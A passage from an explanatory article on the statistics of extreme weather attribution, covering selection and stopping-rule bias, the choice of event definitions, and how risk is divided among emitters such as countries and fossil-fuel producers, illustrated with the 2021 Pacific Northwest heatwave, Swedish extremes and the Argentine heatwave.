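An average that includes infinity is infinite, so the researchers replaced every infinite value with 10,000. They then reported only the lower end of the combined range, 150.

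They called the replacement conservative because it lowers the combined ratio. But 10,000 is arbitrary, and two of the models had larger finite estimates, about 11,000 and 150,000. A different replacement would probably have changed the lower bound of 150, so that bound is hard to interpret as an ordinary confidence limit. The regional observations alone gave a lower bound of 3.2, so the combined bound also depends heavily on the models.

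The model results also depend on the return period of 1,000 years, which came from the fit that includes 2021. Rarer heat has a larger risk ratio, so the true ratio could be higher if the heatwave was rarer than that, or lower if it was more common. Philip and colleagues did not think their general conclusion depended strongly on the exact return period. They also estimated, without needing replacement values, that warming had made the heatwave about 2.0 °C hotter, with a range of 1.2 to 2.8 °C.

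### A record that ends with an extreme

Researchers analysed this temperature record in the summer of 2021 because its last value was extreme. Miralles and Davison (2023), in *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, treat such a heatwave as a *stopping rule*, a condition that determines when data collection ends. Ignoring the rule biases the estimate whether or not the fit includes the last value.

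For example, suppose an extreme has a 1% chance of happening each year, and researchers estimate its probability as soon as it first happens. If they include that event, their estimate is one divided by the number of years they waited, so a wait of 20 years gives 5% and a wait of 200 years gives 0.5%. Averaged over all possible waits, the estimate is 4.7%, almost five times too high. If they leave the event out, the estimate is always zero because the record contains no other events.

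The errors are usually smaller with a fitted distribution, because the other years also influence the curve. But including the last value still tends to make the extreme look too common, and excluding it tends to make it look too rare.

Miralles and Davison propose changing the way the distribution is fitted. An ordinary fit chooses the parameters that make the observed values most probable, by multiplying together the probability densities f(x) of all the years. Their *conditional* fit takes the stopping rule into account:

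f(x1)/F(η) × … × f(xT−1)/F(η) × f(xT)/(1 − F(η))

Here η is the threshold that would have prompted a study, F(η) is the probability that a year stays below it, and xT is the last value in the record. The fit still uses how far the last value exceeded the threshold and how far the others fell short, but the fact that the record ended above the threshold no longer raises the estimated probability of such years.

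They tested this on 1,000 artificial records of 200 values, each ending with a value above a very high threshold. The ordinary fit that included the last value overestimated the 200-year extreme, and the error grew as the threshold rose. The conditional fits were less biased. But no method could reliably recover the return period of the last event. The estimate for an event with a true return period of 1,000 years might easily fall anywhere between 250 and 4,000 years.

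These simulations used a shape parameter of 0.2, which suits rainfall better than heat. With a shape parameter of −0.2, the conditional fits were again less biased than the ordinary fit, but the conditional fit that included the last value gave upper confidence bounds that were too low.

Real data on the rain that flooded the Venezuelan state of Vargas in 1999 show a similar pattern. The ordinary fit gave a return period of 464 years with the event included and 1,207 years without it. The conditional fit with the event included gave 882 years.

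Miralles and Davison also reanalysed the Portland record. They assumed that researchers would have started a study once the hottest day of a year was at least 4 °C above its 1981–2010 average. Their risk ratio compares the probability of exceeding the old record of 41.7 °C in the climates of 2021 and 1951, so it is not comparable with the infinite ratio for 46.7 °C.

| Fit to the Portland record | Risk ratio for 41.7 °C | Return period of 46.7 °C |
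|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with 2021 | 3.3 | 736 years |
| Ordinary, without 2021 | 1.4 | infinite |
| Conditional, with 2021 | 3.8 | 1,830 years |
| Conditional, without 2021 | 1.5 | infinite |

The correction more than doubles the return period but barely changes the risk ratio. The 95% confidence interval for the return period runs from 183 to about 17,000 years. Miralles and Davison suggest that the ratio is more stable because errors in p1 and p0 partly cancel. Removing 2021 from the data still reduces the ratio by more than half, so the published interval of 3.20 to 3.44 for the ordinary fit with 2021 included looks far too narrow.

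Miralles and Davison advise against giving a return period for the event that prompted a study. If one is necessary, they recommend a conditional fit and a statement of uncertainty. For heat, they would keep the event in the fit, because a model fitted without it can imply that the event was impossible. World Weather Attribution allows researchers to include an event if its definition does not depend on the event itself. This deals with the choice of region, but not with the timing of the study or the choice of which events to study. A weakness of the correction is that nobody set the 4 °C threshold before 2021, so Miralles and Davison suggest trying several plausible stopping rules.

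### Raising the upper limit

Other researchers asked whether a better statistical model, fitted without the 2021 temperatures, could have shown that they were possible. A model fitted to data from one weather station ignores nearby stations, which have a similar climate and often record the same heatwaves. An extreme that has not occurred at one station in 70 years may well have occurred at a nearby one.

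Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, fitted a single model to temperatures from 1950 to 2020 at 438 stations in the US Pacific Northwest. The model accounted for greenhouse gases, El Niño, drought and urban growth. Its central estimate of the upper limit on temperature was above the 2021 temperature at more than 96% of the stations.

Risser (2024) applied the idea to 7,992 stations around the world in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*. Risser withheld 1,541 yearly maxima from the fits to test the models, each at least four standard deviations above a typical yearly maximum at the same station. In the traditional single-station model, only 16% of these temperatures had at least a 90% probability of being below the upper limit, compared with 86% in the full spatial model.

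For a station near Nanaimo in British Columbia, which reached 38.0 °C in 2021, the full model gave a finite risk ratio with a central estimate of 6.4 and a 99% probability of being above 1. By the model's best estimates, only 21 of the 1,541 extremes were possible in today's climate but impossible with the greenhouse gas levels of 1901. The proportion was higher for this century, at 11 of 314.

This is good evidence that many "impossible" temperatures reflect a poor estimate of the upper limit, but it does not establish how probable the 2021 heatwave was. The drought index that Zhang and colleagues used for summer 2021 depends partly on that summer's temperatures, so the prediction may have used some information about the heatwave itself. Risser's test also contains only exceptional extremes, so a model whose upper limits were too high everywhere could do well on it. On the ordinary yearly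 maxima used for fitting, the single-station model scored better than the spatial ones.

### How impossible was it?

Zhang and colleagues object that the "virtually impossible" finding depends on a fit that included the heatwave. They cite Bercos-Hickey and colleagues (2022), who found that a GEV distribution fitted the data much worse at many stations once they added 2021. This may mean that the 2021 temperatures came from a different distribution. If so, neither the 1,000-year return period nor the ratio of 390 is reliable.

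Bercos-Hickey and colleagues simulated the heatwave itself in two regional climate models, which avoided the question of how rare it was. They found that human influence had made it about 1 °C hotter, half of Philip and colleagues' estimate. Without that warming, the regional maximum would have been 38.7 °C by the first estimate or 37.7 °C by the second, and even the lower value would have broken the previous record by 3.7 °C.

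The phrase "virtually impossible" describes p0, so we can infer little from it about the effect of warming unless p1 is much larger. According to Zhang and colleagues, McKinnon and Simpson (2022) searched a large climate model ensemble and found that comparable departures from normal occurred only about once in 100,000 years. If that rate holds for the Pacific Northwest, the heatwave was close to impossible even with warming.

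If the return period today is instead 1,000 years, a risk ratio of 150 means that the heatwave would have occurred once in 150,000 years without warming, which fits the claim that it could hardly have happened otherwise. It would have occurred once in 6,400 years with a ratio of 6.4, the central estimate for the station near Nanaimo, and once in 3,200 years with the lower bound from the regional observations. There is fairly strong evidence that warming made the heatwave several times more probable, but much weaker evidence that it could hardly have happened without warming.

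## Two Swedish extremes: how events are defined and chosen for study

In the summer of 2018, nearly all the long-running weather stations in southern Sweden recorded at least 50 days of 25 °C or more. In August 2021, 121 mm of rain fell in 24 hours at a station near Gävle, and the city flooded. In *Exploring the sensitivity of extreme event attribution of two recent extreme weather*, Holmgren and Kjellström (2024) estimated FAR for both events using different definitions, datasets and baselines. Their main estimates correspond to risk ratios between 1.7 and 5 for the heat and between 0.3 and 50 for the rain.

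### How far the ratios moved

Holmgren and Kjellström defined the hot summer by the number of days from May to August that reached 25 °C, because its most unusual feature was how long the heat lasted. For the rain, they used the wettest day of the year.

They estimated p0 in two ways. First, they took it directly from station measurements for 1882–1911, which was possible because Sweden's records go back that far. Second, they adjusted data from the last 30 years to a pre-industrial climate, using a regression on global temperature like the one World Weather Attribution uses. They applied the regression to an ensemble of regional climate models and to several gridded datasets, which estimate past weather at regularly spaced points.

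The table converts their median FARs to risk ratios, using 1/(1 − FAR).

| Event | Baseline | Data | FAR | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2018 | 1882–1911 | 15 stations | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Heat, 2018 | 1882–1911 | 12 stations | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| Heat, 2018 | Regression | Three gridded datasets | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Heat, 2018 | Regression | Regional climate models | 0.8 | 5 |
| Rain, 2021 | 1882–1911 | 10 stations | −0.2 | 0.8 |
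| Rain, 2021 | Regression | Three gridded datasets and the climate models | 0.78 to 0.98 | 4.5 to 50 |
| Rain, 2021 | Regression | ERA5, another gridded dataset | −2.5 | 0.3 |

Even the choice between "above 25 °C" and "25 °C or above" changed the results. Early observers often left out the decimals, so a day of 25.4 °C might appear in the records as 25 °C. A count of days above 25 °C misses such days in the old records but includes them in the new ones, which makes the past look cooler than it was. At the stations, "above 25 °C" gave a FAR of about 0.65 and a risk ratio of 2.9, while "25 °C or above" gave about 0.48 and 1.9. If the observers rounded to the nearest degree, "25 °C or above" may make the past look too warm, because it also counts old days of 24.6 °C.

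The rise from 0.50 to 0.78 comes from leaving out three stations with negative FARs. One, in Linköping, moved from the city centre to an airfield in 1943, which would hide some of the warming. At Karlshamn, new screens around the thermometer probably lowered the later readings. These are good reasons to distrust the two records, but Holmgren and Kjellström picked the stations by their results and gave no separate reason for excluding the third, Kristianstad. Other evidence favours the higher figure. A study of monthly temperatures found that old Swedish summer readings were generally too high, which would make p0 too high and FAR too low.

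They also had to choose a distribution. The GEV distribution fit best in their test but sometimes made p0 zero, so they switched to the Gumbel distribution, a GEV with its shape parameter fixed at zero. They published no ratios for the GEV, so the effect of the switch on the ratios is unknown, though it can be very large, as in the Pacific Northwest heatwave.

The rain estimates differ even on whether such a day has become more or less frequent. Five of the ten stations had a median FAR above 0.5, but only Uppsala's was clearly above zero. The estimates probably differ partly because they describe different events: 121 mm at one gauge for the stations, and an extreme daily total anywhere in a large part of central Sweden for the gridded data. The regression alone does not explain the gap, because when Holmgren and Kjellström applied it to the station records, the values were neither consistently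 higher nor consistently lower. They left ERA5 out of their average, partly because other research had found that it underestimates heavy rain.

They concluded that heatwaves like the one in 2018 have become at least twice as likely, and drew no conclusion about the rain. Both judgements seem right, although a comparison with 1882–1911 includes natural as well as human-caused changes in climate.

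### Why area and duration matter

Averaging over a larger area or a longer period smooths out random variation, because a hot spell in one place partly cancels a cool one elsewhere. The warming itself remains, since it affects the whole area. If n places each have a standard deviation of σ, and each pair of places has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

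In the invented region from the first section, July temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Averaging over 16 such places, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, would halve that to 1 °C. As noted for the Russian heatwave, this halving raises the risk ratio of a 1-in-100 July from about 4 to about 23, and FAR from 0.76 to 0.96, for the same 1 °C of warming.

Averaging a real heatwave over an area much larger than the one it struck usually makes it look less rare, which lowers the risk ratio. But averaging also reduces variability, which raises the ratio, often by more. If the average over the 16 places is only 1.5 °C above normal, that is a 1-in-15 event, but its risk ratio is still about 11.

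Cattiaux and Ribes (2018), in *Defining Single Extreme Weather Events in a Climate Perspective*, found this pattern in the European heatwave of 2003. FAR rose with the area and duration considered, from about 0.3 to 0.9 in one version of the calculation. In a 2019 talk on the same work, with the same title, they noted that FAR was highest at the scale the 2004 study had used, a whole summer over a large part of Europe.

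The scale also affects what we can learn from the event about the future. In a high-emissions scenario, the average European summer becomes as hot as that of 2003 by about 2040, and by 2100 a summer like 2003 would be exceptionally cold. Yet the temperatures in Paris in early August 2003 would still be unusually high for those dates in 2100.

Rain behaves differently because the effect of warming also changes with scale. For the storm that flooded Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, Cattiaux and Ribes estimated from climate models that the wettest day of the year becomes 2.5% wetter per degree of local warming, while the wettest 92-day period becomes only 0.7% wetter. FAR was between about 0.1 and 0.25, and higher for short periods than for long ones.

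Researchers can also ask whether an extreme occurred anywhere in a region, instead of averaging over it. Christiansen (2015) showed in *The Role of the Selection Problem and Non-Gaussianity in Attribution of Single* that looking for similar events over a wide area instead of close to the observed one can seriously change the attribution. Suppose 100 places vary independently, and warming has raised the yearly probability of an extreme at each from 0.0025 to 0.01. The probability of at least one extreme among them rises from 0.22 to 0.63, so the risk ratio is 2.9 for the region, compared with 4 for each place.

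### Choosing the scale at which the event was rarest

Cattiaux and Ribes wanted a rule that would leave less to the researcher's judgement. They propose calculating p1 for every plausible area and period and choosing the combination with the smallest value. For 2003 they proceeded as follows:

1. They took temperatures in Paris for periods of 1 to 92 days, centred on each day of June, July and August.
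2. They adjusted the other years between 1950 and 2015 to the climate of 2003.
3. They fitted a distribution for each period and calculated the probability of a temperature at least as high as that observed in 2003.
4. They repeated the calculation for larger and larger areas that included Paris.

Compared with the hottest period of the same length in other years, the 2003 heat was rarest over 11 or 12 days in early August across France and Spain, with a return period of about 200 years. The Boulder rain was rarest over five days at a single station. The rule did not select the scale with the highest or lowest FAR in either case, which is reassuring, but this evidence comes from only two events.

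One drawback is that smaller probabilities are harder to estimate. An ensemble may contain no event as extreme as the one the rule selects. Cattiaux and Ribes reply that researchers should use better statistical methods instead of choosing a milder event, and accept that some studies will be inconclusive.

The search creates another problem. If it covers the equivalent of 20 independent combinations of area and period, at least one of them will reach a 1-in-200 level in about 10% of years. The return period of 200 years may be correct for early August over France and Spain, but heatwaves just as remarkable at some scale would occur much more often. Stott and colleagues had used a region defined in advance partly to avoid choosing one after they knew where the heat was greatest. Cattiaux and Ribes see no bias in looking for the smallest value if the probabilities are correct. Each probability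 is then unbiased on its own, but anyone who quotes the smallest one should also mention the search.

The scale at which an event is rarest may also differ from the scale at which it did the damage. Philip and colleagues accept defining events by their rarity, but they also define them by their effects. They prefer local temperatures for studying heat deaths and a national average for studying the effect of heat on power supply. Researchers studying Cape Town's drought used the area from which the city collects its water.

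### Choosing the definition with the strongest causal evidence

In *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory*, Kiriliouk and Naveau define the event as a weighted average of rainfall at several places exceeding a threshold. They choose the weights that maximize the probability of necessity (PN).

In a simple version of their model, the probability that rainfall exceeds a high threshold v is proportional to e^(−v/scale), and the scale of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scales. Suppose that human influence has raised the scale from 1 to 1.5 at the first of two places and left it at 2 at the second. With equal weights, the scale of the average rises from 1.5 to 1.75, and for a threshold of 6:

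PN = 1 − e^(−6/1.5) / e^(−6/1.75) = 0.44

With all the weight on the first place:

PN = 1 − e^(−6/1) / e^(−6/1.5) = 0.86

PN has nearly doubled because the event is now heavy rain at the place where human influence changed the rainfall.

This may help with rain, where causal evidence is harder to obtain than for heat. When heat follows a bell curve, PN approaches 1 as the threshold becomes more extreme. Heavy rain often has a distribution with a positive shape parameter, which makes PN level off below 1. If the shape parameter is 0.2 and human influence has multiplied the scale by 1.5, PN cannot exceed 0.87, however extreme the rain.

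Kiriliouk and Naveau applied the method to heavy winter rain in central Europe, using one simulation with all influences on climate and another with only natural ones. They grouped the grid points into 40 regions where heavy rain tends to occur at the same time. The optimal weights gave higher values of PN than equal weights, especially for 50-year rainfall. With the optimal weights, PN was above one half almost everywhere except near the English Channel.

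The drawback of this method is that the researcher chooses the event for its result. The weighted average may not match any flood that people experienced, and a high PN for it is little evidence about other rain in the region. Chance differences between the simulations can also influence the weights, so PN will tend to be too high if researchers estimate it from the same simulations. It would be safer to choose the weights on one set of simulations and estimate PN on another. Kiriliouk and Naveau also caution against drawing general conclusions about rainfall from a single climate model. Philip and colleagues do not choose event definitions to maximize the signal of climate change, because people ask about the most extreme weather or the weather that did the damage.

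### Brown's four filters

Researchers also have to decide which events to study. In *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* (2025), the climate scientist Patrick Brown of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research centre, argued that these decisions distort the literature as a whole. He cited a catalogue by the website Carbon Brief of more than 600 studies, covering about 750 extreme events and trends. Climate change had made about 75% of these more intense or more likely, and 9% less so. The IPCC is much more cautious about changes in many kinds of extreme weather. Brown attributes much of the difference to four filters: which events occur, what researchers choose to study, what gets published and what the media cover.

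The first filter operates even if researchers are impartial. Suppose human influence has doubled the yearly probability of drought from 1% to 2% in 1,000 regions and halved it from 1% to 0.5% in another 1,000. An average year now has 20 droughts in the first group and 5 in the second, compared with 10 in each without human influence. A team that studies all 25 will correctly report that 80% of them have become more likely, although drought has become rarer in half the regions. The average risk ratio in its studies will be 1.7, although droughts overall are only 1.25 times as frequent as they would be without human influence.

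The average FAR does not have this problem. The FAR is 0.5 for each of the 20 droughts and −1 for each of the other 5:

(20 × 0.5 + 5 × (−1)) / 25 = 0.2

This average equals the FAR for all droughts together, 1 − 20/25, because each region enters the sample in proportion to its p1, and p1 multiplied by FAR is p1 − p0. The team has to study every drought or a random sample of them, and keep the negative FAR values. The average would still miss any kind of event that human influence had made impossible, because such events never enter the sample.

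Brown illustrated the first filter with a climate model. Across all locations, warming had made 50-year droughts about 1% less intense. Where such droughts occurred in the simulation of this century, warming had made them 18% more intense. The effect is real, but its size is uncertain because his description suggests that he used the same simulation to find the droughts and to measure the change. If so, chance droughts would raise both the number he found and the change he measured. Philip and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020 that researchers study events less often when those events have become rarer.

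For the second filter, Brown's main evidence is that the catalogue contains 205 studies of extreme heat and only 57 of extreme winter weather. He adds that researchers rarely study the windstorms outside the tropics that the IPCC expects to become less frequent in the Northern Hemisphere. Because heatwaves have become more common and cold spells rarer, he cannot tell from these counts how much of the imbalance comes from choice. He would need to compare the number of studies with the number of damaging events of each kind. Difficulty probably does not explain the shortage of studies of extreme cold, since scientists can attribute cold about as confidently as heat. Brown's suspicion also has support from inside the field, as Philip and colleagues wrote that selecting events because a positive result is expected "often seems to be the case in the literature".

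Brown says that publication bias "could be playing a role" but gives no count of unpublished studies. Researchers do publish null and inconclusive results. About 16% of the cases in the catalogue fall into neither of his two groups, and Holmgren and Kjellström published their inconclusive result for Gävle. According to World Weather Attribution's *Methods*, the initiative has completed more than 100 rapid studies, of which 26 also appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so journals cannot have filtered most of its results. The initiative abandons some studies, for example when no climate model is good enough, and a public list of these would help show whether the completed ones are typical.

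Media coverage can distort what the public believes without affecting any estimate. Brown's example is a 2024 study in which the organisation Climate Central found that warmer seas had strengthened recent hurricanes. Although 134 news outlets covered it, one widely reported study cannot show that journalists neglect null results. Brown's criticism of the study's method is stronger. The main results left out changes in the atmosphere that weaken hurricanes, and when the researchers tried to include these changes, the effect on wind speed fell by more than a third.

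The contrast with the IPCC is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Brown relies on a table of changes that scientists can already distinguish from natural variability. A substantial change in a rare event may not yet be distinguishable. If a 100-year flood becomes a 50-year flood, the expected number of floods that size in a 50-year record rises only from 0.5 to 1.

### One estimate and a tally of estimates

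Choosing to study a flood because it killed many people does not change its p1 or p0. The choice affects a single estimate only if it also enters the calculation, for example when a temperature record ends with the extreme that prompted the study, or when researchers draw the region around the worst heat. Selection can distort a tally of studies much more easily, because the collection can be unrepresentative even if every estimate in it is correct. In 2016 the National Academies discussed selection bias as a problem for interpreting collections of studies.

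World Weather Attribution tries to limit the problem with rules for starting a study. Philip and colleagues say the choice of event should depend only on how severe its effects were, never on the expected result. They recommend considering losses both in absolute numbers and as a share of the population or economy, so that events in small countries also qualify. In *How do scientists assess the impact of human actions on extreme weather* (World Economic Forum, 2021), scientists from the initiative said that finding no effect is just as useful scientifically as finding an increase.

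The rules leave room for judgement. According to the same article, the group sometimes studies smaller events "closer to home" if they generate enough interest. In an interview with Mongabay (2025), a group member said it had adjusted its criteria over the years and that record temperatures could prompt a heatwave study. Warming makes such records more frequent, so choosing heatwaves this way still applies the first of Brown's filters, even if nobody considers what the study is likely to find.

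The group also needs adequate observations, a suitable model and enough staff. It aims to complete about 20 studies a year, according to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre. Its choice of events therefore favours places with good weather records and, because of media demand, places that attract attention. This may not inflate the tally, because risk ratios for extreme heat tend to be largest in the tropics, where many of the countries with sparse records lie. Studying those countries more might raise the average.

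A stricter approach is to study every event that meets a fixed condition. World Weather Attribution's *10 years of rapidly disentangling drivers of extreme weather disasters* covers the ten deadliest weather disasters since 2004 in EM-DAT, an international disaster database. Some of them, such as the cyclone that killed more than 138,000 people in Myanmar in 2008, had never had an attribution study, so the researchers carried out new analyses. They found that climate change had intensified all ten disasters. In 2025, other researchers extended the approach to a whole catalogue of heatwaves.

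A fixed list prevents researchers from picking events by their expected results. But ten disasters are a small sample, and a database contains only disasters that happened and were reported. To learn how extremes have changed overall, researchers need to estimate p1 and p0 for the same kinds of event everywhere, whether or not one has recently occurred. Risser and colleagues took this approach for 58 regions.

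## The Argentine heatwave of 2013–14: dividing an event among several causes

In the southern summer of 2013–14, large parts of Argentina had their highest temperatures on record. An earlier study had found that human influence made the heatwave about five times as likely. In *Assigning historic responsibility for extreme weather events* (2017), Otto, Skeie and three co-authors asked how much of that change came from the emissions of individual countries. The change is difficult to divide because when several causes act together, their separate attributable fractions do not normally add up to the fraction for all of them.

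### Taking one emitter away

Otto and Skeie's team subtracted a region's past emissions from the global total and estimated how often the heatwave would have occurred in the resulting, slightly cooler world. Inside Climate News' *How Responsible Is Each Country When an Extreme Climate Event Strikes?* gives the heatwave a probability of about 1 in 12 with everyone's emissions and 1 in 15 without the European Union's. It attributes a 37% increase in risk to the EU, 34% to the United States, 21% to China and 18% to India.

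The EU's figure of 37% does not match the two probabilities. An increase from 1 in 15 to 1 in 12 is 25%, and rounding cannot explain the gap, so the 37% probably comes from a different calculation. Other summaries of the study also vary. World Weather Attribution's *Assigning historical responsibilities for extreme weather events* gives 28% for the United States, and *Assigning historical responsibility for extreme events*, from the climateprediction.net project, gives a range of 19% to 60% for the EU. The team used two statistical methods, but World Weather Attribution described the differences between them as small compared with the responsibility assigned to each region.

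Even a single pair of probabilities can produce several percentages. If the heatwave is five times as likely as it would be without human influence, a probability of 1 in 12 today means 1 in 60 without that influence. Removing the EU's emissions lowers the probability by:

1/12 − 1/15 = 1/60

This is 20% of today's risk, 25% of the risk without the EU and 100% of the risk without any human influence. All three percentages are correct, so it is hard to interpret one without knowing which risk it refers to.

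The result also depends on which gases the researchers count, and from what date. Jan Fuglestvedt of CICERO, the Oslo research centre where some of the team worked, said such choices were "not only scientific but also moral and political".

### Why the fractions add up to more than 1

Suppose two equal causes, A and B, have each warmed July by 1 °C in the invented region from the first section. That is half a standard deviation each, and a July of 25 °C now occurs once in 100 years. The bell curve gives these numbers of hot Julys:

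| Causes present | Hot Julys per million |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10,000 |
| A alone, or B alone | 2,354 |
| Neither | 440 |

If the weather stays the same and only the warming changes, as in the causal reading of the 2003 heatwave, the 10,000 hot Julys fall into three groups:

- 7,646 needed both causes.
- 1,914 needed one of the causes, and either was enough.
- 440 would have been hot anyway.

Removing A prevents the event in the 7,646 Julys when it needed both causes, which gives A an attributable fraction of 0.76. Removing B prevents it in the same Julys, so B's fraction is also 0.76. The two fractions add up to 1.53 because the sum counts those Julys twice.

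Removing both causes prevents 9,560 hot Julys, a fraction of 0.96. That total includes the 1,914 Julys for which either cause was enough, so removing only one would not prevent them.

We can also start from a world with neither cause and add A. The number of hot Julys then rises from 440 to 2,354, an increase of 1,914, or 0.19 of the present risk. Adding B alone gives the same figure. The two sum to 0.38, because neither cause alone produces the hot Julys that require both.

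| Calculation | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one cause from today's world | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| Add one cause to a world with neither | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Remove both | | | 0.96 |

The fractions would add up if each degree of warming produced the same number of extra hot Julys, but in the tail of a bell curve, the second degree produces four times as many as the first. The fractions don't add up even with an exponential tail. If causes A and B each double the risk, the FAR is 0.5 for each alone and 0.75 for both together, which is less than their sum of 1.

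Epidemiologists have long known that the attributable fractions for a disease can sum to more than 100%. For example, the inherited disorder phenylketonuria causes severe intellectual disability if a child with the faulty gene eats a normal diet, which contains the amino acid phenylalanine. A special diet from birth prevents most of the harm, and so would a working gene. Nearly 100% of the disability is therefore attributable to the gene and nearly 100% to the diet. These fractions add up to nearly 200% because each describes what would happen if one cause were removed while the other remained.

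### Averaging over the order of removal

If someone removes A first and then B, A accounts for 0.76 of the present risk and B for 0.19. In the opposite order the figures swap. Either way the total is 0.96, but the cause that goes first gets most of it. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players, averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders:

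(0.76 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.48

A and B each receive 0.48, and the two shares add up to 0.96. The rule divides the 7,646 hot Julys that needed both causes equally between A and B, and does the same with the 1,914 for which either cause was enough.

Removing A while B remains cuts the present risk by 76%. If B has already gone, removing A cuts it by a further 19 percentage points. A's Shapley value, 48%, is the average of these two reductions, with each order of removal weighted equally, so it is not the effect of removing A in either case. Someone deciding whether to eliminate A needs to know what will happen to B. The Shapley value also differs from the probability of necessity. Under the assumptions used for the 2003 heatwave, A's probability of necessity is 0.76, which is above the civil-law threshold of one half, while its Shapley value is just below it.

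The shares also depend on how we group the causes. If we count B as two equal emitters, A's Shapley value falls from 0.48 to 0.45, although nobody's emissions have changed. We could count the EU as one emitter or 28, and the choice would affect every other country's share.

A division whose shares add up correctly can still be causally wrong. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an imaginary bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit, even though the bank never looked at her credit. Removing one cause at a time also gives the wrong answer. Neither factor appears to matter, because the bank would also have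 rejected a man with Alice's credit score or a woman with a better one.

Urbaniak and colleagues get the intuitive answer by changing Alice's gender while holding fixed that she never failed a credit check. The objection is weaker for greenhouse gases from two countries, because both warm the same air in the same way. An equal split between equal emitters is therefore a reasonable convention for sharing a bill, as long as nobody mistakes it for the effect of removing one of them.

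A simpler convention, the "market share" approach, sets a company's share of the cost equal to its share of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. Some plaintiffs have used it, according to Harrington and Otto (2019). The shares add up automatically, but Harrington and Otto point out that the approach assumes damage rises linearly with cumulative emissions. If A had supplied three quarters of the warming in the example and B one quarter, market share would give them 0.72 and 0.24 of the present risk, compared with Shapley values of 0.68 and 0.28.

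### 213 heatwaves and 180 producers

*Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) applied source attribution on a much larger scale. It covers 180 carbon majors, the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement. These include companies such as ExxonMobil, state-owned firms such as Saudi Aramco, and whole countries such as the former Soviet Union. Together, the 180 account for 57% of human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850.

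The team started with all 226 heatwaves that EM-DAT lists for 2000–2023, and kept 213 after checking the fitted distributions and the link with global temperature. They then proceeded in three steps:

1. They simulated the historical climate with all emissions, and again without the carbon dioxide and methane of each producer in turn. The difference in global temperature was that producer's contribution to warming.
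2. They fitted a GEV distribution to the temperatures for each heatwave's region and dates, following World Weather Attribution's protocol.
3. They used the fitted distribution to convert each producer's warming into a change in the heatwave's intensity and probability.

For the probability, Quilcaille and colleagues calculated the effect of removing one producer from today's world and the effect of adding it to a world without the others, then averaged the two. With two causes, this average is the Shapley value. With more than two, it counts only the orders in which a cause is added first or last, and the shares need not add up to the total. If ten equal causes had produced the 2 °C of warming in the invented region, this method would give each of them 0.128 of the present risk. The shares would add up to 1.28, although removing all ten causes would eliminate only 0.96 of the risk. Quilcaille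 and colleagues considered an exact division impossible to compute and presented theirs as an approximation. They checked it by adding up the contributions for each heatwave, and dropped one heatwave, in Cyprus in 2022, because the sum did not match the total probability. The check allows for statistical uncertainty, so it cannot show that the other sums are exact. Averaging over a random sample of orders would give a closer estimate of the Shapley values.

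Climate change had made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more probable. The median heatwave of 2000–2009 was about 20 times as likely as it would have been in 1850–1900, and the median heatwave of 2010–2019 was about 200 times as likely. For 55 heatwaves the ratio was at least 10,000, and the study calls these events "virtually impossible" without human influence. The count of 55 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 158.

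The producers' contributions to intensity are easier to interpret. In this model, a heatwave's temperature rises linearly with global temperature, so each extra bit of warming adds the same amount of heat regardless of the order in which contributions are counted. In 2010–2019, climate change had made the median heatwave 1.68 °C hotter, with 0.47 °C coming from the 14 largest producers and 0.38 °C from the other 166. Together, all 180 carbon majors were responsible for about half of the added heat.

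### Could one company make a heatwave possible?

Quilcaille and colleagues found that the emissions of the former Soviet Union, the largest producer, had made 53 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Even the emissions of Elgaugol, the smallest, had done so for 16. The researchers concluded that the "sole emissions" of such producers would have made these heatwaves possible.

The formula does not support that conclusion. It takes a producer's average contribution to the probability and divides it by the probability in the pre-industrial climate:

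producer's ratio = 1 + contribution / pre-industrial probability

Suppose a heatwave has a probability of 0.01 today and one in a billion in the pre-industrial climate. A small company's emissions have raised today's probability by 0.0001 and, on their own, would have raised the pre-industrial probability by 1%. The average of these two increases is about 0.00005, so the formula gives a ratio of about 50,000. But the company's emissions alone would leave the probability at about one in a billion, and removing them would lower today's probability by only 1%. The ratio is so large because the formula compares a contribution that depends on everyone else's warming with the probability in a climate without that warming.

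Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense heatwaves* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, but made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04 °C hotter on average. In the invented region, removing 0.04 °C of warming would make a 100-year July about 5% less likely. That is a real effect for one company, but far too small to make such a July impossible. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2026) still described the individual contributions in a conference abstract as "sufficient" to make between 16 and 53 such heatwaves possible.

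Published reactions have focused on other issues. Scientific American noted that many of the estimates are highly uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare. It also quoted Karsten Haustein, a climate scientist at the University of Leipzig who refereed the paper, as saying, "We absolutely can allocate blame, and we absolutely should."

Researchers must choose whom to hold responsible for emissions before they run any simulation. The study assigns a producer all the emissions from its products, including those from fuel that its customers burned. Quilcaille and colleagues defend this as consistent with corporate reporting standards and say it leaves room for other views of responsibility. The counterfactual also assumes that if one company had produced nothing, its competitors would not have sold more. If they had replaced part of the lost supply, removing the company would have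 prevented less warming than the study estimates.

Quilcaille and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the data. The producers' records cover only 75% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement, so the industry's true contribution is probably larger. But burning fossil fuels also releases particles that cool the climate, and counting them would reduce the industry's contribution by about 10%. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where many go unreported.

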